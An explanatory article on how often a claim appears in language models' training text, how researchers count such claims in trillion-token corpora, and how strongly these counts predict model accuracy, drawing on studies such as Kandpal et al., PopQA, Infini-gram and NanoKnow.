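# How the frequency of a claim in training text predicts what language models assert

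## What does it mean that repetition predicts what a model says?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which draw most of what they state about the world from the very large amount of text on which developers first train them. Some claims appear in that text many thousands of times and others only once, and its documents often contradict each other. Researchers have studied how well one can predict a model's statements by counting how often they appear in the training text, and the answer depends a good deal on what one counts.

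### How a model learns from text

Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that takes some words and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In their illustration, the model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, a program picks one word from this distribution, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't matter here.

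The probabilities come from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Most of the text in the corpora that developers have described comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that publishes snapshots of the web, each with billions of pages. Developers add Wikipedia, books and computer code. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) reports totals of 4 trillion tokens for a small OLMo model and 36 trillion for a Qwen3 model. Developers also filter the text, partly to remove duplicate pages, so a claim's frequency in the corpus can differ from its frequency on the web. Outsiders can rarely check the corpus because, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), many developers release a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but only a few projects also release the training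 data.

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word at each position in the corpus. The training program then calculates a penalty, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually comes next. The loss is close to zero if that probability was high and large if it was low. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more likely in that context. Nobody marks sentences as true or false at this stage, so the program adjusts the weights in the same way for both.

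Pretraining produces a base model, which can answer questions only because answers are likely continuations of questions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The web contains many lists of questions with answers, and much text about Darwin, so "Charles" is a probable next word and "Darwin" a probable one after that. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or another model rated one higher, and then on problems whose answers a program can check. The instruction stage uses hundreds of thousands of examples, which is little text compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. This stage can change how a model answers without supplying much of the model's information about geography or history.

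### Why the training objective rewards frequency matching

Suppose that the same opening words occur N times in the corpus, and that three different answers follow them, n₁, n₂ and n₃ times. The model has to give one set of probabilities, q₁, q₂ and q₃, to all N cases, because the words that precede the answer are identical. Its average loss is

L = −(n₁ log q₁ + n₂ log q₂ + n₃ log q₃) / N

Moving a tiny amount of probability, ε, from answer 1 to answer 2 raises the loss by about ε·n₁/(N·q₁) on the cases where answer 1 follows, and lowers it by about ε·n₂/(N·q₂) on the cases where answer 2 follows. If n₁/q₁ and n₂/q₂ differ, moving probability in one direction or the other lowers the loss, so at the minimum the ratio of count to probability is the same for every answer. Since the probabilities sum to 1, that ratio must be N, and each answer's probability qᵢ equals its share of the total,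 nᵢ/N, which is called frequency matching.

The same result holds for any number of possible answers. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) states that, for any distribution of next words, the expected loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the model's distribution and the text's and is zero only when they match. Even a perfect match leaves some loss, because the text is not fully predictable. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) identifies that remainder as the conditional entropy of the text. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (Sathe and Sarawagi, 2024) illustrates the match with a corpus in which the words "The United" occur in many places with different continuations. Once training has converged,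 the probability the model gives each continuation should equal the fraction of those places where it appears.

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) opens with a figure, labelled hypothetical, in which "Canada" appears with "Toronto" 246 times, with "Ottawa" 19 times and with "London" 8 times. If these were counts of answers to "The capital of Canada is", and there were no other answers, the three cities' shares of the 273 answers would be about 90%, 7% and 3%. The table gives the average loss for four possible sets of probabilities, using natural logarithms.

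| Toronto | Ottawa | London | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7% | 3% | 0.38 |
| 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.47 |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.10 |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 2.79 |

The geography in the bottom row is correct, but its score is by far the worst. Training on such a corpus would move a model away from the correct answer. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of work on rare facts, describes this as a mismatch between the training objective, which rewards likely text, and factual accuracy.

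The answer a user sees also depends on how the program picks a word from the distribution. If it always takes the most likely word (greedy decoding), the answer is Toronto every time. If it samples in proportion to the probabilities, the answer is Toronto about 90 times in 100, Ottawa about 7 times and London about 3. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers avoid greedy decoding for ordinary writing because it produces generic, repetitive text, and that a common compromise is temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises Toronto's probability to over 99% in this example. Another common method, nucleus sampling, keeps only the most likely words needed to reach a chosen total probability. If that total is 90%, Toronto reaches it alone, so Ottawa can never appear.

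A model may match the frequencies of its corpus perfectly and still produce more lopsided output. Under greedy decoding, for example, it outputs a claim with 51% of the probability every time.

The derivation describes the best possible model. Real models fall short of it because training is imperfect, data are finite and the network cannot represent every distribution. More importantly, the derivation applies only when the preceding words are identical. Sathe and Sarawagi observe that long stretches of text seldom repeat, and a question that someone types today may not appear in the corpus in that form. The model then has to generalise from other passages, and the mathematics does not settle which passages are relevant to the question. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a model follows the frequency of a *claim* or only the frequency of a string of words.

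### Claims, co-occurrences and fame

For the Canada numbers, Kang and Choi counted the documents in which both terms appear, whatever the document says about them. They used whole documents because searching for terms close together would have taken too much computation. The count for Canada and Toronto can therefore include hockey reports and pages on house prices that never call Toronto the capital, and even pages explaining that it isn't.

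- **Claim frequency** is the number of documents or passages that assert a given claim, here "Toronto is the capital of Canada". For a real corpus it is presumably small.
- **Co-occurrence count** is the number of documents in which two terms both appear, whether or not a claim links them. In the hypothetical figure it is 246 for Canada and Toronto.
- **Entity popularity** is how often people mention or look up a person, place or thing, and researchers often measure it by Wikipedia page views. Toronto's popularity is the same whatever the question.

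Claim frequency, co-occurrence and fame can predict three different answers when a model is asked for Canada's capital. Most documents that name the capital presumably name Ottawa, so a model that followed claim frequency would answer correctly. A model that followed the co-occurrence counts in the figure would answer Toronto. One that favoured the most famous city might well answer London, which co-occurs with Canada least often of the three.

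Researchers use co-occurrence partly because it is easy to count by computer, whereas counting claims requires some way of reading them, and partly because it is often a fair proxy for claims. A sentence that contains both "Canada" and "Ottawa" has a decent chance of stating how the two are related. A model can use the same regularity in training. If the presence of one word is usually enough to predict another, the model can lower its loss without encoding the relation between them.

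Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested whether this happens. They further trained existing models on 20 pairs of invented facts, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion, with each fact worded in ten ways. They then compared the probability of the city's name after "The capital city of Andoria is" with its probability after the same words plus "not". The two probabilities were nearly equal. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered every direct question correctly, but only 58.2% of multiple-choice questions and 38.8% of questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. When the training passages instead conveyed each fact indirectly, with other cities appearing just as often beside the country, these two scores rose to 98.8% and 92.5%.

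This is good evidence that a model can learn which words go together in place of the fact that connects them. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the training data contained only twenty invented facts in ten sentence patterns. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pretraining may succeed with common facts because it exposes a model to many more variations. The Canada case doesn't prove anything by itself either. Zhang and colleagues cite the answer "Toronto" as an error that models make, but Kang and Choi used it in a figure to illustrate an idea, which they then tested with other facts and real models.

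### Three statements that are easy to confuse

The phrase "repetition predicts what a model says" can mean any of the following:

1. Models answer questions about frequent facts more accurately than questions about rare ones.
2. When the corpus contains competing answers to the same question, the model asserts the more frequent one.
3. The model asserts the more frequent answer even when that answer is false.

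The statement about accuracy compares different questions, such as the capital of France and the birthplace of a minor painter, and it can hold even when no false claim competes with the true one. Frequency matching does not imply it. If a fact appears once in the corpus and nothing contradicts it, its share is 100%, and an ideal model would give it a probability of 1. Some other mechanism has to explain why models do worse on rare facts. Badhe and colleagues point to the size of the training signal. The expected adjustment to the weights from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, and later adjustments from more common material can overwrite it. A model can also keep its loss low on rare facts with a generic guess. In their example, a model may describe a person born in eighteenth-century France as a peasant because that is statistically likely.

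When documents give competing answers to the same question, the support share is more informative than the absolute count. The support share is the fraction of documents endorsing a claim among those that take a side on it. For example, twenty thousand documents may assert a claim while forty thousand assert the opposite, giving the claim a support share of one third. Frequency matching is directly relevant to this case, provided the model treats differently worded documents as answers to the same question.

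The statement about falsehood matters most and is the hardest to establish. On most factual questions the most repeated answer is also the true one, so a model that followed the majority would usually give the same output as one that gave more weight to reliable sources. Only questions on which the majority is wrong can distinguish them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) interpret earlier work as suggesting that models resolve contradictions in their training data either by claim frequency or by a bias toward sources that look trustworthy. Evidence that models are more accurate on frequent facts, however strong, cannot show which they use.

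### Asserting and believing

A model asserts a claim when it outputs the claim to answer a question or complete a sentence. It believes the claim if it keeps doing so when the prompt is worded differently, though "believes" here implies nothing about inner experience. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Toronto", but answers "Ottawa" when a user asks where the Canadian government sits, has asserted that Toronto is the capital without believing it.

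Some researchers require more than assertion before they count a claim as a model's belief. Slocum and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents that presented false facts as true, then tested whether each claim carried over to related tasks, survived challenge, and resembled true statements in the model's internal activity. One of their models solved physics problems as if gravity followed an inverse cube law, yet identified that law as false when they asked it to criticise a text that stated it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats stability as a matter of degree and measures how far a model's support for a statement persists across its other beliefs. Averaged over statements, the median score among the twelve models tested was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs, so beliefs may be a good deal firmer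 in one domain than in another.

Studies of frequency mostly measure what models assert. Kang and Choi, for instance, gave their models sentence templates such as "The capital of Canada is" and checked whether the correct word ranked first. Such a result shows what a model outputs for that wording, but further tests are needed to find out whether the answer holds when the question changes.

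## How is a claim counted in trillions of words?

Researchers count claims with software because a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to finish a trillion words. The count depends on the rule they choose. Suppose the claim is that Dante was born in Florence. The table shows how four rules would treat five invented one-sentence documents if the software made no mistakes.

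| Document | Exact phrase | Both words | Both entities | Endorses the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante was born in Florence. | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Alighieri was born in Florence. | no | no | yes | yes |
| Dante died in exile from Florence. | no | yes | yes | no |
| Dante the bulldog won a prize in Florence, Alabama. | no | yes | no | no |
| It is a myth that Dante was born in Florence. | yes | yes | yes | no |

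Only the last column shows claim frequency. Researchers usually apply one of the easier counting rules, or read a sample and estimate the total from it. The easiest measure does not use the corpus.

### Page views

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a widely used set of about 14,000 questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question comes with the number of Wikipedia page views for its subject and for its answer, and *Information Anxiety in Large Language Models* (2024) ranks the questions by the average of the two. Page views work well for ambiguous names because each Wikipedia article has a single subject. For example, *To Know or Not To Know?* (2024) could look up Jaguar the company alone, which is difficult to do by searching text for "Jaguar".

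However, page views measure how often people read about a topic, which can differ from how often the topic appears in the text a model learns from. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compares page views for 2024 with how often each name appears in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.35. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a stronger correlation between page views and the probability that a model assigns to the name itself, averaging 0.70 across 22 models and ranging from 0.51 to 0.85.

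These results are less contradictory than they look. The 200,000 articles contain only about 100 million tokens, so an obscure name may appear once or not at all, which makes its ranking depend heavily on chance. The higher figure describes how familiar a name is to a model and isn't based on counting anything in a corpus. Page views can probably separate famous entities from obscure ones, but they can't show how often people have asserted a particular fact about an entity.

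### Exact phrases

An index lets a program count a phrase in a large corpus without reading the whole text each time. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array. To build one, the program takes the text from each position in the corpus to the end, sorts these stretches alphabetically, and stores their starting positions in that order. For the toy text "aabaca", the sorted list is a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca, ca. The four entries that begin with "a" are next to each other, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. This method works for a phrase of any length. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens, and on one of them, RedPajama, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed index less than half the size of the text, which let the team cover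 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025.

Exact search quickly finds every occurrence of a phrase, but only in one wording. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb-Edu, a 1.4-trillion-token collection of educational web pages, and found "olympics gold medalist" 838 times. The more natural "olympic gold medalist" appears 95,816 times, and versions spelled "medallist" add about 23,000 more. A search for the first wording alone would have found less than 1% of these occurrences.

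Yoneda and colleagues' program finds such variants by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. This is of limited help for counting facts, because words with similar uses can have different meanings. The program scored "olympics silver medalist", which is a different result, as closer to the original query than "olympic gold medallist", which only changes the spelling. It also works word by word, so it cannot match "U.S." with "United States".

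Liu and colleagues also tested how well counts of exact strings predict the next token. Their predictor finds the longest run of words at the end of a prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus, then gives each possible next token a probability equal to its share of the continuations of that run. It predicted 47% of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29% for a version that could look back only four tokens. It was good at completing common phrases and half-finished names, but not at recalling facts, such as which name should come next. A language model that answers factual questions well presumably draws on passages that an exact search would not connect with the question.

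### Documents and sentences that contain both terms

Searching for documents that contain two terms, wherever each appears, avoids much of the problem of paraphrase. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, built a tool for this and applied it to ten corpora. Its index lists the documents in which each word occurs, so a search for two terms returns the documents on both lists. Many later studies use the tool.

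This rule works poorly on long documents, where two terms can count as co-occurring even if they are hundreds of pages apart. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in both RedPajama and The Pile is an encyclopedia of the social sciences with over 28 million tokens. It adds one to the co-occurrence counts of a vast number of unrelated pairs.

*From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) counts a fact when a sentence names both of its entities. It also accepts aliases, so "Boeing" can stand for "Boeing Commercial Airplanes". This method still counts sentences that mention both entities without stating how they are related, and it misses facts spread over two sentences.

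Duplicates affect all of these counts. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile and about half of those in RedPajama are exact copies of another document. Whether to count the copies depends on whether the goal is to measure how often a model trains on a claim or how many sources make it. Elazar and colleagues detected duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each document's text. Changing a single character is enough to produce a different fingerprint, so lightly edited copies still count as separate documents.

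### Identifying the people and places

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched for entities instead of words. They ran an entity linker, a program that matches each name in a text to a database entry, over 2.1 terabytes of training text. This took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the documents in which the linker had found both Dante Alighieri and the city of Florence.

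Kandpal and colleagues checked 300 of the documents by hand, each paired with a trivia question. A third contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained some relevant information, and 40% contained none. They describe this as a precision of about 60%, but the relevant figure for claim frequency is closer to a third. That fraction probably varies from fact to fact, since two famous entities have many more reasons to appear on the same page than two obscure ones. If it does vary, the error can change the ranking of facts from rare to common, which a constant fraction would not do.

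The hand check covered only documents that the linker had found, so it could not show how many the linker had missed. Kandpal and colleagues also dropped questions with a count of zero because they judged that the zero was probably the linker's mistake. That is reasonable, but it also removes questions about any fact that really was absent from the corpus.

Even so, counting pairs of entities was clearly better than counting single entities. When the two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning either one alone no longer predicted whether models answered correctly. This is also a reason to be careful with page views, which describe one entity at a time.

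An entity linker does not resolve pronouns or phrases such as "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) added software that does, and could tell whether "Buffalo" meant the city or its football team. Over 97% of the passages it retrieved mentioned the entity, compared with as few as 27% for string searches. But labelling English Wikipedia, about 3.6 billion tokens, took five days on eight high-end graphics processors. Wikipedia is only 0.09% as large as the text used to train OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, so labelling that whole corpus at the same rate would take about 15 years.

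### Reading for the claim

The remaining option is to have a language model read the passages. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) did this in *NanoKnow* for 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google. For each question, they retrieved the 100 most relevant documents from the corpus, searched them for the answer as a string of text, and asked a language model whether the surrounding passage answered the question. String matching found an answer for 73.9% of the questions, and the figure fell to 66.2% after the model's check. One question that failed the check was who had won the previous year's women's college basketball championship. The correct answer, South Carolina, appeared in a sentence about another team's loss to South Carolina. The method can't measure how often very common facts appear, because it counts at most 100 documents per question.

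A passage can discuss a claim without endorsing it, so the strictest method sorts documents by the position they take. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) used GPT-4o to label documents as supporting a disputed medical claim, opposing it or neither. This separates denials from assertions, which none of the simpler rules can do. Satire and quotation are still hard to classify, because a parody of a false claim may use the same words as a sincere statement of it.

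The strictest count may not always be the best predictor. If pretraining leaves a model as insensitive to the word "not" as Zhang and colleagues' training on invented capitals did, a page that denies a claim may still make the model more likely to repeat it. A count that leaves out denials would then miss that influence.

### A worked case: hospital abbreviations

The other half of Jia and colleagues' study shows how much a stricter count can help. They tested whether models could expand the abbreviations that fill doctors' notes. They first used Elazar and colleagues' tool to count the documents that contain both an abbreviation and its full form. Many of these documents are irrelevant. For example, "CA" can stand for cancer or California, and a page about a Californian hospital may well use "CA" for the state and also mention cancer.

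They therefore drew a random sample of up to 500 documents for each pair and asked GPT-4o whether the abbreviation had its clinical meaning in each one. They then multiplied the fraction that did by the total number of documents containing both terms. In a made-up example, if 20,000 documents contain both terms and 300 of the 500 sampled are relevant, the estimate is 0.6 × 20,000 = 12,000. Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between about 11,100 and 12,900. The method is much less precise when relevant documents are rare. If only 5 of the 500 are relevant, the true fraction could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%.

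Jia and colleagues compared these estimates with the accuracy of four models on an existing test of 147 pairs of abbreviations and meanings, using three corpora. The correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, against 0.44 to 0.66 for the raw counts. Filtering improved the correlation in all twelve combinations of model and corpus, by 0.04 to 0.13. The gain was consistent but modest, so the raw counts had already captured most of the relationship.

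For a second test, they took 100 abbreviations from one hospital's discharge notes. This time they also estimated how many documents use each abbreviation in its clinical sense without spelling it out, such as "fx" for fracture, and kept the larger of the two estimates. The table compares some of the results for Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models, with the number of times each abbreviation occurs in the notes.

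| Abbreviation | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimate) | Occurrences in hospital notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 111,475 | 82,950 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

The two sets of counts had a correlation of just 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance with 100 abbreviations. AVSS is routine in the hospital but almost absent from the web text, and every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. This is only one question, but it illustrates why the count has to come from the training text and not from the setting where people will use the model. Claude answered 96% of the questions correctly. Its training corpus is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether AVSS appeared more often in that corpus or Claude learned more from a few examples.

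### Why most counts are estimates

Most widely used models are trained on private corpora, so researchers generally count in a public corpus and assume that the private one is similar. For GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues counted in OpenWebText, a 39-gigabyte collection of web pages, and scaled the counts up to the estimated size of GPT-3's corpus.

There is decent evidence that counts from one corpus can stand in for counts from another. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents for the same trivia questions in four large corpora collected by different groups, and the counts had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jia and colleagues found that a model's accuracy was no more closely related to counts from its own corpus than to counts from another. LLaMA 7B's accuracy, for instance, had a correlation of 0.56 with counts from RedPajama, an open reproduction of its training data, and 0.64 with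 counts from Dolma. Part of the RedPajama index had become unavailable, so Jia and colleagues used the relevant fractions from other corpora, but the raw counts show the same gap.

A substitute corpus can therefore show fairly well which of two facts is more common. It is much less reliable for the number of times a model has read either one, for several reasons:

- Developers deliberately repeat some sources. The many duplicates in The Pile exist largely because its creators included certain collections more than once.
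- Training can pass over the same text several times. Gottesman and colleagues trained versions of their models on one, two, four and six passes through Wikipedia, so the same count in the files corresponds to very different amounts of reading.
- Filters remove text unevenly. Jia and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the filters for C4, another web corpus, disproportionately excluded some health-related material.
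- The public version may differ from the one that developers used. Elazar and colleagues note such a mismatch for six of their ten corpora.

Researchers can count a claim directly only when a model's developers release its training text. OLMo is the main example among general-purpose models, and *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare page views with the model's exposure to each entity. Nanochat, a family of small models that Andrej Karpathy released, trains entirely on a public selection of about 97 million FineWeb-Edu documents, which allowed Gu and colleagues to trace answers to particular pages. The largest nanochat model they tested has 2.2 billion parameters (weights), and the OLMo model in Jia and colleagues' study has 7 billion. Both are small compared with the leading commercial systems, so the most exact counts come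 from models that may need more repetitions to learn a fact than larger ones do.

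## How closely does accuracy follow frequency?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to answer a question correctly when more documents mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. On average, accuracy rises by very roughly ten percentage points each time the number of documents increases tenfold. But models also get many questions about frequent facts wrong, so the count is a poor predictor of whether any single answer will be correct.

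### Accuracy against document count

Kandpal and colleagues used two sets of questions, TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions, which contains Google queries. They tested two families of models whose training text is public, GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion). Each prompt gave four sample questions with answers before the test question, and the model's answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one. They then grouped the questions by document count (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and calculated the accuracy for each group.

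The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of the trivia questions that had around 10 relevant documents in the training corpus, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in every model tested, and results were similar on the Natural Questions dataset.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are harder by measuring human accuracy on Natural Questions. They used questions that five people had each answered with a Wikipedia page in front of them, and scored one person's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern, so questions about rare facts are not harder to understand. However, these people were reading the answer from a page, so the comparison can't show whether the facts are equally easy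 to remember.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this more directly by deleting documents. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, picked 100 trivia questions from each group, and removed every document that mentioned both of a question's entities, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a new model on the remainder and compared the two on the selected questions. The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the original model had answered few of those correctly.

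This is good evidence that models learn the answers from these documents, though the new model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which probably made it slightly worse at everything. The experiment also compares only having all the relevant documents with having none, so it doesn't test whether removing half would lower accuracy by the amount the curve predicts. To test that, researchers have to insert invented facts into the training text a chosen number of times.

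### Accuracy against page views

The questions in PopQA cover 16 types of relation, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports results for ten models. The best, a version of GPT-3 called davinci-003, answered 35% correctly.

Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of relation, but with a lot of scatter. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and whether the answer was right was only about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model tested and about 0.4 for davinci-003. Such correlations stay below 1 even when the underlying relationship is strong, because each answer is scored as either right or wrong. Still, at a correlation of 0.4, popularity accounts for only about 16% of the variation in the outcomes.

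The relationship between accuracy and popularity also depended on the type of question. Accuracy rose steadily with popularity for questions about film directors, but for questions about which country something is in, it was high and did not vary with popularity in any model. A model can often guess a country from the name of a place or person, and it can do fairly well on questions about colour by frequently answering "red". A correct answer about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned the fact.

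### Counts from the model's own training text

For the nanochat models, Gu and colleagues used their stricter count, which includes only training documents that a language model judged to answer the question. They sorted the questions into four bands, from 1–5 documents to 51 or more. The models answered closed-book, without documents or search. In the models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters, accuracy more than doubled from the lowest band to the highest.

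They also tested the 1.9-billion-parameter model on questions for which they had found no supporting document. It answered only 0.8% of these Natural Questions correctly, compared with about 20% of those with support. Some of the unsupported questions were hard to answer for other reasons, such as the one about the previous year's basketball champions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

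Accuracy did not rise with frequency in the smallest nanochat models, which have 561 million parameters. Gu and colleagues suggest that models of this size lack the capacity to memorise facts, but even smaller models learned plenty of facts in an experiment by Christoph and colleagues. A simpler explanation is that these nanochat models could barely answer questions in this format, which makes their results poor evidence about memory. They answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, and only about 2% of the Natural Questions even when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

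Christoph and colleagues trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million parameters and four different network designs, on the same five billion tokens of Wikipedia. Two of the designs, GPT-2 and Llama, are transformers, like most current language models. The other two, xLSTM and Mamba2, process text in sequence and carry forward a compressed record of what came before. The BEAR test turns a question into a list of statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is" followed by each possible answer. The model's answer is the statement to which it assigns the highest probability. This is easier than producing an answer unaided, because the list always includes the right one.

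They then fitted a curve to the results. If x is the number of Wikipedia sentences that name both entities, the probability of a correct answer is

F(x) = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^α

where α is a number fitted separately for each model. A larger α means that the model learns more from each sentence. When x is zero the formula gives 12%, which reflects lucky guesses, inferences from other facts and sentences that the count missed. The table shows the fitted values, the number of sentences at which each curve reaches 50%, and the accuracy that Christoph and colleagues measured on rarer and more frequent facts.

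| Model | Parameters | α | Sentences for 50% on the fitted curve | Accuracy, under 1,024 sentences | Accuracy, 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 209M | 0.084 | 840 | 26.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, medium | 355M | 0.098 | 320 | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama, small | 208M | 0.103 | 240 | 29.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama, medium | 360M | 0.120 | 110 | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM, small | 247M | 0.086 | 710 | 26.4% | 79.4% |
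| xLSTM, medium | 406M | 0.100 | 280 | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2, small | 172M | 0.087 | 660 | 26.8% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2, medium | 432M | 0.106 | 210 | 30.5% | 81.4% |

Within each design, the medium model needs fewer than half as many sentences as the small one. Design matters too, since the small Llama model needs fewer sentences than the medium GPT-2 or xLSTM model. Small differences may be due to chance, because each model comes from a single training run.

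The table probably also overstates how many sentences models need to reach 50%, because the formula fits frequent facts badly. For the medium Llama model, it predicts 62% accuracy at 1,024 sentences, but measured accuracy on facts at or above that count was 85.4%. The fitted curve doesn't reach that level until about three million sentences, far more than most pairs of entities could share in Wikipedia. The true curve must therefore be steeper than the fitted one somewhere in the upper range.

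### The shape of the curve

For the largest BLOOM model, accuracy rose by about 30 points as the number of documents increased a thousandfold, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. The fitted curve for the medium Llama model gives 19% at one sentence, 34% at ten, 49% at a hundred and 62% at a thousand, a gain of 12 to 15 points for each tenfold increase. For the small GPT-2 model, the gain is 10 to 12 points. These gains are similar to BLOOM's partly by coincidence, because the BLOOM test counts documents and requires an exact answer, while the test for the other two models counts sentences and supplies a list of options.

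If accuracy rises by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in documents, each additional document adds less than the one before. Suppose that amount is 10 points. Going from 10 documents to 100 adds 10 points with 90 more documents. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 also adds 10 points but takes 9,000 more, so each one adds a hundredth as much on average.

The curve has to flatten because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The Wikipedia models were 79% to 89% accurate on facts that appeared in more than 1,024 sentences, and the medium models were not consistently better than the small ones on these facts. But no particular count ensures high accuracy for every model. On trivia questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, Kandpal and colleagues found that the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, so the smallest must have answered fewer than a quarter of them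 correctly.

Curves like these look smooth partly because each point averages many questions. Suppose someone asks the largest BLOOM model one trivia question with 10 relevant documents and another with 10,000. If the chances of a correct answer are 25% and 55%, and the outcomes are independent, the model will get only the question about the more frequent fact right about 41% of the time, and only the question about the rarer fact right about 11% of the time. In almost half of cases it will get both right or both wrong, so the results will not reflect the difference in frequency.

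Some of the scatter comes from counting errors, since two facts with the same count may have had very different amounts of real support. Some also comes from differences in how easy the facts are to guess.

### When a model knows the fact but gets it wrong

A model may also fail to produce a fact that it has learned. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which Llama-2-7B-chat responded correctly to one wording of a question and wrongly to another. For example, it could complete "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but when asked a question about Barrow's professional field, it replied that the field was not clear from the biographical information provided.

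They sorted about 200 such errors by hand into wrong names, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant replies, and compared the type of error with the subject's page views over the past year. They found no significant correlation. Wrong names made up 55% of the errors both for subjects with fewer than 10,000 views and for subjects with more than a million.

Because the sample contained about 50 errors from each popularity band, this result can show what kinds of error the model makes but not how often it makes them. In a separate analysis, Jiang and colleagues found somewhat more failures for less popular subjects, although the correlation was weak. They also selected only facts that the model had answered correctly at least once, which excludes most cases where rarity had prevented learning. Frequency may therefore strongly affect whether a model learns a fact but have much less effect on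 whether it can produce the fact when the wording changes.

How often an entity appears can also matter separately from how often a given fact about it appears. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024), He, Wang and Wang further trained four models on 46 million facts from Wikidata. Each fact appeared once in the dataset, as a subject, a relation and an object. They then tested the models on facts about the 5% of entities that appeared most often and the 15% that appeared least often. All four models memorised facts about the more frequent entities better, even though training repeated facts more often when a model predicted them badly.

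One possible reason is that a new fact is easier to store when the model has already stored many others about the same entity. But the models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, and may have learned some of the popular facts then.

### Supplying the document

Frequency matters much less when the prompt contains the answer. In retrieval, a program searches for documents and adds them to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues tested an ideal version of this by giving GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts. The usual trend also reversed, with accuracy falling slightly as the number of relevant training documents increased, as it had for people.

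They then tried a realistic version, in which a standard keyword search picked three paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models did better than without documents at every level of frequency, and the gain was again largest for rare facts. The search was a little more likely to find the right paragraph when the fact was common, so accuracy still depended somewhat on frequency.

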